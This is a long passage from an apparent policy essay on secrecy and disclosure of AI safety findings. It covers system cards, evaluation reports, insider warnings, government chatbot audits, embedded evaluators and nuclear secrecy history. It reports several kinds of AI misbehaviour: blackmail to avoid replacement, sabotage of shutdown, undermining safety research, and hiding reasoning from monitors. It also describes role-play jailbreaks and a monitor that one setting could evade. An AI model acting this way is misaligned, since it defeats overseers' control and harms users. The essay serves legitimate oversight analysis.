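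Grades can also lose their value. Ho reported in 2012 that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grades didn't help diners choose. Voluntary disclosure creates a different problem. *Incomplete Disclosure* describes a voluntary grading system under which weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants published their grades to stand out, while some of the best restaurants didn't publish theirs. An AI company's silence may likewise be an unreliable sign that it has something to hide.

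### When disclosure fails

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure mostly fails, whatever the product. For it to work, lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to present it fairly, and people have to notice, read, understand and use it. A failure at any step defeats the purpose. Each new document also competes with the others for attention, and many people would rather have advice than data. They say legislators keep passing such laws because disclosure costs the public budget little and looks like action.

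The case against disclosure is strongest for documents that companies give to individuals, such as mortgage forms and terms of service. It is weaker for the Toxics Release Inventory, which journalists and investors read on the public's behalf.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure schemes for *Full Disclosure* (2007) and reached a more hopeful conclusion. A scheme works, they argue, when the information becomes part of the routine of both the people who use it and the companies that supply it. A diner sees the grade on the door before going in, and the owner notices the empty tables. (They counted restaurant grades as a success, partly because of the hospital figures that Ho and colleagues later disputed.)

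Suppose Brindle, the fictional chatbot company, published both its finding on unsafe doses and its laboratory trial with novices. A warning beside each answer about medicines would reach users when they needed it, much like a hygiene grade on a restaurant door. Users would have no similar occasion to use the trial's results. Legislators, insurers and investors could use them, so Brindle would have to write the trial report for those readers.

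### The blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card that described a test set in a fictional company. The testers gave the model emails showing that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to expose the affair. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* reported that it did so in 84 per cent of runs, and cautioned that this figure needed context.

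Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, described headlines that said the model "will scheme" and social media users who attacked Anthropic over another result in the same card, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for wrongdoing. Some said the results made them distrust the company. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform, had told Goldman before the launch that publishing its safety standards would put pressure on other companies to improve. Goldman thought the backlash might lead those companies to disclose less.

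The fear that backlash deters companies from publishing safety reports is reasonable but hard to confirm. OpenAI and Google had released models without safety reports before the backlash, so it can't have caused those omissions. xAI launched Grok 4 without a report seven weeks after the backlash, but no public evidence links the two. Anthropic has continued to publish long system cards.

The coverage also misled people. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* found that most reports failed to stress that the researchers had set out to make the model commit blackmail. Aengus Lynch, who led Anthropic's study of the behaviour, explained that if the model planned to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line saying he was on a plane, and kept removing options until the harmful one looked best. The model could still have accepted being replaced. Lynch wanted a shocking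 demonstration because he thought it was important to teach people what the risks look like.

In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published a critique of such tests, arguing that many relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and that people often exaggerated the results, though some studies were sound. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already dismissed the blackmail result, writing that it was easy to steer a model towards a result that would make headlines. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the company had been very open about deliberately putting the model under stress.

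The May headlines probably gave readers a false idea of how Claude behaves in ordinary use, and fewer of them will have seen the correction. But Sacks and the institute could attack the method only because researchers had published it. By the end of the summer, anyone following the argument knew more about what the test could prove than they had in May.

### Do the reports support their conclusions?

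AI companies' reports often give results without explaining why they are reassuring. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) uses OpenAI's report on o3 as an example. The model did so well on the first of four biology tests that OpenAI said the test was close to losing its usefulness, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged that its models had not quite reached the ability to give novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. It didn't explain how it had reached that view or what score would have led it to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues found that the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 also gave no concrete result that would have disproved their conclusions.

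The scores may also be too low. Stein-Perlman notes that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. The model does not seem to have been dangerous, but the reason Meta gave for thinking so was wrong. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem is.

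A 2026 review suggests that longer reports have not solved this problem. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because they depended on Anthropic's internal tools or very large computing budgets. The card did include the British institute's worrying finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks, but the reviewers thought Anthropic had placed it quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They saw similar problems in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors'.

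*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. If Brindle claimed that its chatbot "cannot help terrorists" because the outside firm's attacks on its filter no longer worked, the claim would fail this check. The firm tested one filter against its own attacks, and a stolen copy of the model would have no filter.

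### Who reads a system card?

Nobody appears to have published a survey of who reads system cards or what they remember. According to Willison's *System Card*, the card for Claude Opus 4 is 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of its predecessor. At 400 words a page and an ordinary reading speed, it would take more than three hours to read. By comparison, students who joined the fictitious network NameDrop spent less than a minute on its terms of service.

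Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Goldman, accepts that few people will read these documents. He wrote that the people who need them are those who, like him, try to keep track of the technology so that it doesn't cause serious unintended harm, and that they are "a minority in the world". If he is right, low readership is not an argument against publication, but the public depends on a few specialists to read the documents carefully and explain them plainly.

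Shorter documents might widen the audience. In an experiment described in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 people (65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public) wrote an email for or against the use of an AI system, using either a full report or a short illustrated card. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails, although some found it too simple for complex decisions. The experiment concerned the risks and benefits of particular uses of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about dangerous capability evaluations. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Aspen Institute, December 2024) proposed a similar document for legislators, a plain-language summary that companies would supply voluntarily.

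### Warnings from insiders

Insiders' warnings reach far more people than any system card. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least 10 people who had quit the biggest AI companies by June 2025 over grave concerns about the technology. More left in February 2026, including an Anthropic researcher. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Hubinger publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

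Coxon published no test results, so his critics focused on him. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* objected that he had been at Anthropic for at most five months, after about three years at OpenAI, and called it odd that such a recent hire was already a whistleblower. How long he had worked there has little to do with whether he was right, but readers had almost nothing else to judge him by.

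An Axios report of 24 November relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI believed that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or given false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Others thought the problem could be solved, according to the Argentine news site Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly.

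The business site Inc. Russia pointed out that nobody outside the companies can assess the danger, because they keep the details of unreleased models secret. The public received a warning from people it could not identify, with no threshold, score or method. The warning is still somewhat credible, because a couple of dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one, and OpenAI had said on 18 November that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is true, and it makes the secrecy about internal models matter more.

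Outsiders can sometimes supply better evidence by testing released products. In May 2025, soon after OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, Palisade Research reported that o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Other researchers could try the same test, which would be impossible with a model that only employees use.

### What voters said in 2026

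Most Americans had little trust in companies or officials on AI well before these warnings. The Pew Research Center found in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that 59 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The experts it surveyed were only slightly more trusting.

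In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported a similar share for data centres in its own exit poll, although voters did not rank them as the most important issue. Most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and large majorities opposed a data centre in their community.

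These polls don't show that voters were weighing risk findings. In CBS's earlier polling, opposition to data centres came largely from worries about the environment and resources. People can see a data centre and argue about it at a planning meeting, but they hear about a biology score only through headlines, if at all. Secrecy may therefore have shifted the debate about AI towards what people can observe more than it quietened it, but no poll appears to have tested that.

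### Laws that rest on evidence nobody can check

Someone who uses secret evidence to argue for a law asks opponents to trust the people who want it. If that trust is misplaced once, it can be hard to recover. After a chemical attack in Syria in August 2013, British MPs voted 285 to 272 against the government's motion on military action there. The prime minister, David Cameron, admitted that the Iraq war had poisoned public opinion, because the intelligence used to justify it had been wrong. The United Nations later confirmed that the attackers in Syria had used the nerve agent sarin.

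AI policy has had a smaller version of this dispute. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues asked people at a hackathon to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, using a version of Meta's Llama 2 model with its safeguards removed. They reported that some participants got nearly all the key information they needed. The researchers withheld the hazardous details and proposed making developers legally liable for misuse. Critics objected that nobody had tried the same task with only the internet, so the experiment could not show how much the model had helped. Including that comparison would have put no one in danger, and its absence let opponents dismiss the proposal without engaging with the risk.

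Defenders of secret evidence reply that legislatures have long passed laws about nuclear weapons and espionage based partly on what intelligence agencies tell them in private. This is a fair argument for governments, because other officials with clearance can check their claims. It is weaker for companies and campaign groups, whose claims get no such check unless they arrange one.

They can also reply that publishing part of the truth may mislead people as badly as hiding it. If Brindle published only the success rates from its laboratory trial, a newspaper could accurately report that a chatbot had more than tripled amateurs' success at a skill needed for germ warfare. Readers would not learn that the procedure was harmless, that the amateurs used a version nobody can buy, or that the public version has a filter. If Brindle left the trial out, readers would wrongly conclude that it had found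 nothing. Brindle could give a careful journalist what the May 2025 coverage mostly lacked by stating those three facts on the first page, along with the result that would have changed its decision.

Brindle would still look worse than a rival that published nothing. Reviewers can reduce this disadvantage by also naming the rival and asking whether it ran the same trial and what happened.

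## Who could check secret findings on the public's behalf?

Reviewers can compare what Brindle, the fictional chatbot company, has published with what its rivals have. They can't tell whether its account of the laboratory trial is complete unless someone they trust has seen the full results. Legislators, government auditors and outside evaluators could check those results for the public, but each works under different limits.

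| Who checks | What they can see | What they may tell the public | Who can remove them or end their access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Classified briefings from the agencies they oversee | Classified facts only after a formal vote | Party leaders in each chamber, and voters |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most federal agencies' records; AI products as an ordinary customer | Nearly everything except classified or hazardous detail | Only Congress can remove its head |
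| Evaluators working inside AI companies | Internal systems, staff and documents, as far as the contract allows | What the contract allows | The company |
| Auditors under the White House accord | What the company agrees to show them | The accord promises no public reports | The company |

### Legislators with clearance

The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed a year later, after investigators found that American agencies had spied on citizens and plotted to kill foreign leaders. By law, the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and agencies brief the members in secure rooms. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit the briefing to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee.

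This arrangement failed when the National Security Agency began wiretapping without warrants in 2001. The White House told only a few legislators. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in July 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme because he was not a technician or a lawyer and could not consult his staff. The wiretapping continued, and the public learned of it from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

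Congressional oversight failed in March 2013, when Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked the agency's documents.

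A senator who heard in a secure room that a model had scored 71 per cent on a biology test might need an expert to explain the score and permission to repeat it. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. The Senate committee can also vote to publish classified information, though the full Senate decides if the president objects. But either chamber can punish members who break its secrecy rules, and the Speaker of the House can change who sits on the House committee. Speaker Kevin McCarthy kept two Democrats off it in January 2023, and Speaker Mike Johnson replaced its Republican chairman two years later.

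No congressional committee appears to have a standing right to see AI test results. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, so they can ask about its classified benchmark. Other committees oversee CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Congress is in a better position than the campaigners who requested the White House testing framework, because officials can't use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold records from Congress. The president could still claim executive privilege. Committees can also subpoena AI companies, but the majority party normally decides whether to do so.

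Some legislators do hear secret findings. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a public hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports a later, milder account from an unnamed official, who said that the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, which left the public with a senator's brief remark and an anonymous official's account.

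The new Congress may ask for more. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, predicts that legislators will ask CAISSI which models it now evaluates and whether staff changes have affected its independence. A single committee with its own security-cleared technical experts could probably ask better questions than several committees that each oversee part of the subject.

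### What government auditors found with ordinary accounts

GAO tested the four chatbots without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools. The report is dated 16 October 2026, and GAO released it on 18 November.

The investigators chose two scenarios, a bomb in a city and an attack on the electricity grid, and randomly assigned two products to each. They tested the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Every product refused at first, but the investigators got round the refusals with known techniques, such as role-playing, and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. According to MeriTalk (2026), they then assembled the information into plans, adding material from outside sources and their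 own experience. After consulting experts and visiting sites, they judged the plans "largely viable", though the plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match any scheduled event.

GAO tested each of the four products once and got past the safeguards every time. If a determined tester had the same chance of success with each product, and that chance were below 47 per cent, four successes in four attempts would happen less than 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The safeguards of spring 2026 therefore probably failed about half the time or more against such a tester. The tests show less about any single product, because by the same reasoning one success is compatible with a failure rate as low as 5 per cent.

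GAO withheld its prompts and labelled the products A to D because it feared that more detail would help others repeat the experiment. Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, so it could not say how much they had helped. Critics made the same complaint about the 2023 experiment with Llama 2 and the 1918 influenza virus. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its task. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added.

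OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 ChatGPT responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI said three of the original responses fell short of its policies. If those three came from the 325, that is less than 1 per cent. But the investigators got information that GAO thought an attacker could use, and an attacker can keep trying, so a low failure rate is not very reassuring.

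All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Outsiders can't confirm this, because they don't have the prompts and OpenAI did its rerun itself. Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share to help the company reproduce the results. GAO could also give the prompts to CAISSI or the UK AI Security Institute, which could run them on current models and publish how many still work.

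GAO is hard to silence because its head serves a 15-year term, and it needed no company's permission to buy a subscription. But a subscriber can't use a version without safeguards or read a company's internal results. GAO has much more power over federal agencies, and a committee could ask it to find out what CAISSI has tested since it stopped publishing. It might learn less about the NSA's benchmark, because it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

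### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with much the same access as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first example. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so changing one setting hid an agent from it. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have found this flaw.

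In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host such evaluators permanently and to let them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that as recently as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

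Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they and the company got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve whole reports, but it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

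The claims about the negotiations rest on anonymous sources, and the companies' positions were still changing that week. The contract language is firmer evidence. A contract Reuters saw and the excerpts OpenAI has published can both require evaluators to get the company's consent before publishing confidential information. To explain a danger, an evaluator may need to disclose something the company considers a trade secret. Anthropic's approval rule would apply to new firms, which probably have the least power to refuse it.

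An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, shows how a company can exert control over outside evaluators without a veto. They examined how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI planned to host them for two days, but the work took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They could not question the model involved. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. Unlike redactions, those changes are not visible to readers. The researchers stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admitted that some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting reflected a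 fear of deterring other companies from inviting evaluators in.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter saying evaluators need, at a minimum, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may withhold criticism even if the company doesn't censor them.

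In November, the week California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations will get access to unreleased models, training data and staff as each project requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

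### How much they see and how much they publish

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sorts outside evaluators' access into three levels. At AL1 they can question the model and read its answers but learn little about how the company built it. At AL2 they also see some of its inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and get substantial information about its training and safeguards. At AL3 they can inspect the whole model, retrain it and read comprehensive records. AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while AL3 suits a model that is far more capable than earlier ones. Evaluators also need enough time, and the British institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

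Wide access benefits the public only if evaluators can report what they find. Charnock and colleagues set out four options, which the table applies to an evaluation of Brindle's biology filter.

| Option | What the public would learn about Brindle | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | The public cannot press Brindle to fix anything |
| A statement that the review took place | Who reviewed the filter, why and when | People may mistake the review for approval |
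| A summary report | Also that some attacks got through, what the evaluators could not see, and what they recommend | Readers cannot judge the evidence |
| A detailed report | Also how the evaluators attacked the filter, and that 3 of 50 attempts worked | More work, and more risk of exposing secrets |

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive material but not findings that merely look bad, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepts. Serious problems that it leaves unresolved would go to its board and, if that failed, to a government body.

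An exit clause would let a company block a report as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but people would suspect that a blocked report contained bad findings, so a company might still avoid reviews it expected to go badly.

### Who picks the White House accord's auditors?

The companies check their own findings. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Each company promised internal monitoring, a team to check that the monitoring works, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and a committee of its own board to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*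 (2026) quotes the four promises at length, and none of them includes telling the public what an auditor finds.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no testing method. The companies are to develop standards among themselves. OpenAI has said its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the accord, so it has already chosen at least some of its assessors.

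On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December, and its board committee is to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies' minimum standards for their internal controls are also due by 31 January, so auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

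Auditors have noticed the lack of rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal. In the Federal News Network opinion piece *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in rules, which would probably send work to established firms like theirs.

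Independent evidence shows that the choice of auditor matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors had routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system reported far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

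Assigning auditors to six AI companies would be easier than assigning them to hundreds of factories. Checking the auditors' work would be harder, because there is no settled technique for measuring a model's danger as there is for measuring smoke from a chimney. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to.

### Black bars, deadlines and sealed reports

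METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, leaves out some supporting context without marking each redaction, although the companies had no right to approve the report.

A second body could review each redaction. The United States has tried this with state secrets. In 1992 Congress created a board of five outside experts to decide which records on President Kennedy's assassination could stay secret, and only the president could overrule it. Another panel, of officials from several agencies, hears appeals from people whose declassification requests were denied. It has released at least part of the disputed material in most of its decisions. Those results weaken Sagar's doubt that anyone but the keeper of a secret can judge it, at least for documents that are decades old. A similar panel for AI would need a biologist, a security specialist and someone with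 no ties to the companies, and it would have to decide within days.

Delayed release works only if the date is hard to move. The law on the Kennedy assassination records required full release by October 2017 but let the president postpone it. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed it, and many passages stayed secret until 2025. A delay in Britain was shorter but more damaging. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, seven months after a general election.

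Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details even if the maker hasn't finished. The deadline works because the team can publish without the maker's consent. An evaluator embedded in an AI company would need a contract that gives it the same right, except for details that would still be dangerous after a fix.

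A sealed commitment can prove that nobody has altered a report since a particular date. Before Brindle sees a draft, the evaluator runs the file through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing one comma in the draft would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. If the draft later comes out, or a judge reads it in private, anyone with the file can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match.

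If the sealed text were only a test score, an outsider could calculate the string for every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before sealing it. It can also seal each paragraph separately and print the string in place of a redacted passage, so that readers can later check that passage on its own. If METR and Redwood had sealed their first draft, a trusted reader could one day have compared its tone with the published report's. Rockefeller's envelope served a similar purpose in 2003, but it depended on the people who guarded the room.

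A sealed report can still be inaccurate. A company could also seal a favorable version and an unfavorable one, and later open only the favorable one. A public register with a single numbered entry for each test, like the one for clinical trials, would make such selective disclosure much harder.

### Is a trusted expert enough?

Even if an honest checker has full access, voters still have to rely on someone else's judgement. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule, because other people can still ask who made the expert the boss. A biologist who has read Brindle's whole file has no special competence to decide whether a useful chatbot is worth the risk. John Dewey argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how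 to repair it, so experts who don't hear from the public may work on the wrong problem.

The journalist Walter Lippmann offered an answer in *The Phantom Public* (1925). No citizen can master every question a government faces, and people sensibly rely on inspectors when they board an aircraft. Lippmann thought the public can judge how the parties to a dispute behave, and in particular which of them is least willing to submit its claims to an inquiry and accept the result. On this view, voters can do without Brindle's 48 questions as long as they know whether Brindle let an outsider read them, and what it did when the outsider objected.

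Lippmann's reply works well for test methods and hazardous details, which most people could not assess anyway, but badly if the checker also keeps the results secret. An evaluator who reports only that Brindle's chatbot is "acceptably safe" has decided for everyone how much danger is acceptable. If she reports instead that 13 of 20 novices succeeded with the chatbot and 4 of 20 without it, and that nothing in the redacted material changes those numbers, voters can argue about whether to accept the risk.

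## Does secrecy harm democracy more for AI than for weapons?

Critics of AI companies argue that secrecy about chatbots harms democracy more than secrecy about weapons, because the public uses chatbots and private firms profit from them. Nuclear technology is a good test of that claim. The United States has restricted nuclear information by law since 1946 but later opened many of the files, so historians can see what officials withheld and why. Secrecy about bomb designs seems to have done citizens fairly little harm, but secrecy about fallout, medical experiments and reactor accidents did a great deal. The findings AI companies hold are more like these than like bomb designs.

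### Secret from birth

An official normally has to decide to classify information before it becomes secret, but nuclear information is secret from the start. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the material that fuels them, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of a manual on American secrecy rules, calls such data "born classified". The rule applies even to data produced by people who have never worked for the government, so a physicist could in principle be barred from sharing her own work. Since 1998 only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can apply the rule to privately produced information.

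Scientists started nuclear secrecy themselves. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement suggesting that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. This is a strong example of justified secrecy, and it shows that publishing even a single number can be dangerous. But a wartime enemy could have used that number to build a reactor, whereas a rival of Brindle, the fictional chatbot company, could not learn how to build its model from the model's biology score.

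After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over nuclear work from the Army. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, refused a similar request in 1979. It planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, an activist who had worked out from public sources how a hydrogen bomb is built. Morland wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The Energy Department sued. In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication and wrote that he saw no reason why people needed the technical details for an informed debate. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had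 printed much the same information. No higher court decided whether the law can stop a private citizen from publishing what he has worked out himself.

Warren's argument is persuasive for technical details. People didn't need Morland's diagrams to know that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. The argument also applies to the questions in Brindle's biology test, but not to the result, which is how the public would learn that there is a danger.

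The government already had evidence that outsiders could design a bomb. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory hired three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design one from unclassified information, and its experts apparently judged the result credible. The exercise resembled a dangerous capability evaluation with people in place of a model. But a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make, whereas someone who learns the wording that defeats Brindle's filter needs only an account to use it. The case for keeping hazardous details of that kind secret may therefore be stronger for AI than it was for bombs.

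### What the AEC told people downwind

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) conducted 100 atmospheric nuclear tests at its Nevada site between 1951 and 1962. A 1957 AEC booklet told residents that the best thing to do about fallout was not to worry. Helen Nisson, who lived about 125 miles downwind in Utah, recalled in Time's *Atomic Test Case* that her children played outside as the clouds passed over, while the government kept saying that it wouldn't hurt them. Her son Sheldon, who was five when the tests began, died of leukaemia.

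Fallout from the first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico in July 1945, contaminated packaging made in Indiana and Iowa for X-ray film. After the Nevada tests began, the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to notify photographic companies in advance so they could protect their stock. It gave no such notice to parents whose children drank fresh milk, the main way radioactive iodine reached them. In 1997, the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause 10,000 to 75,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer in the United States.

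Fallout also travelled much further than most people realised at the time. In *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2026) combined historical weather data with a model of how particles drift and found that fallout from the 1945 test had reached 46 states within ten days. The results depend on uncertain assumptions about the explosions and particle size, but for most counties the model's estimates for later tests were within a factor of five of the cancer institute's estimates, which were based on measurements.

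In spring 1953 ranchers near the test site lost thousands of sheep. The AEC announced the following January that radioactivity was not responsible. *ContamiNATION* (2024), by the anti-nuclear campaign group Beyond Nuclear, says the government then classified all the evidence to the contrary, thwarting the ranchers' lawsuit. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against the ranchers concluded that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court overturned that finding.

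People who blamed fallout from the nuclear tests for their cancers did not sue until 1979, after they learned of their exposure (Monson 1985, *Allen v. United States*). By then, the governor of Utah had released 11 pounds of secret federal documents on the tests, the journalist Stranaham reported. The judge, Jenkins, tried 24 of the claims brought by 1,192 plaintiffs as examples. In his ruling, *Allen v. United States* (1984), he wrote that the case was partly about what the government had a duty to tell people near the test site. He found that officials had not warned residents adequately and awarded $2.66 million for ten of the victims.

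The families never received the money through the courts. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because federal law shields the government from lawsuits over its deliberate policy choices, according to LSU Law Center's *Atomic Fallout Cases*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Congress apologised in 1990 and offered $50,000 each to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers.

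### Experiments, lawsuits and public relations

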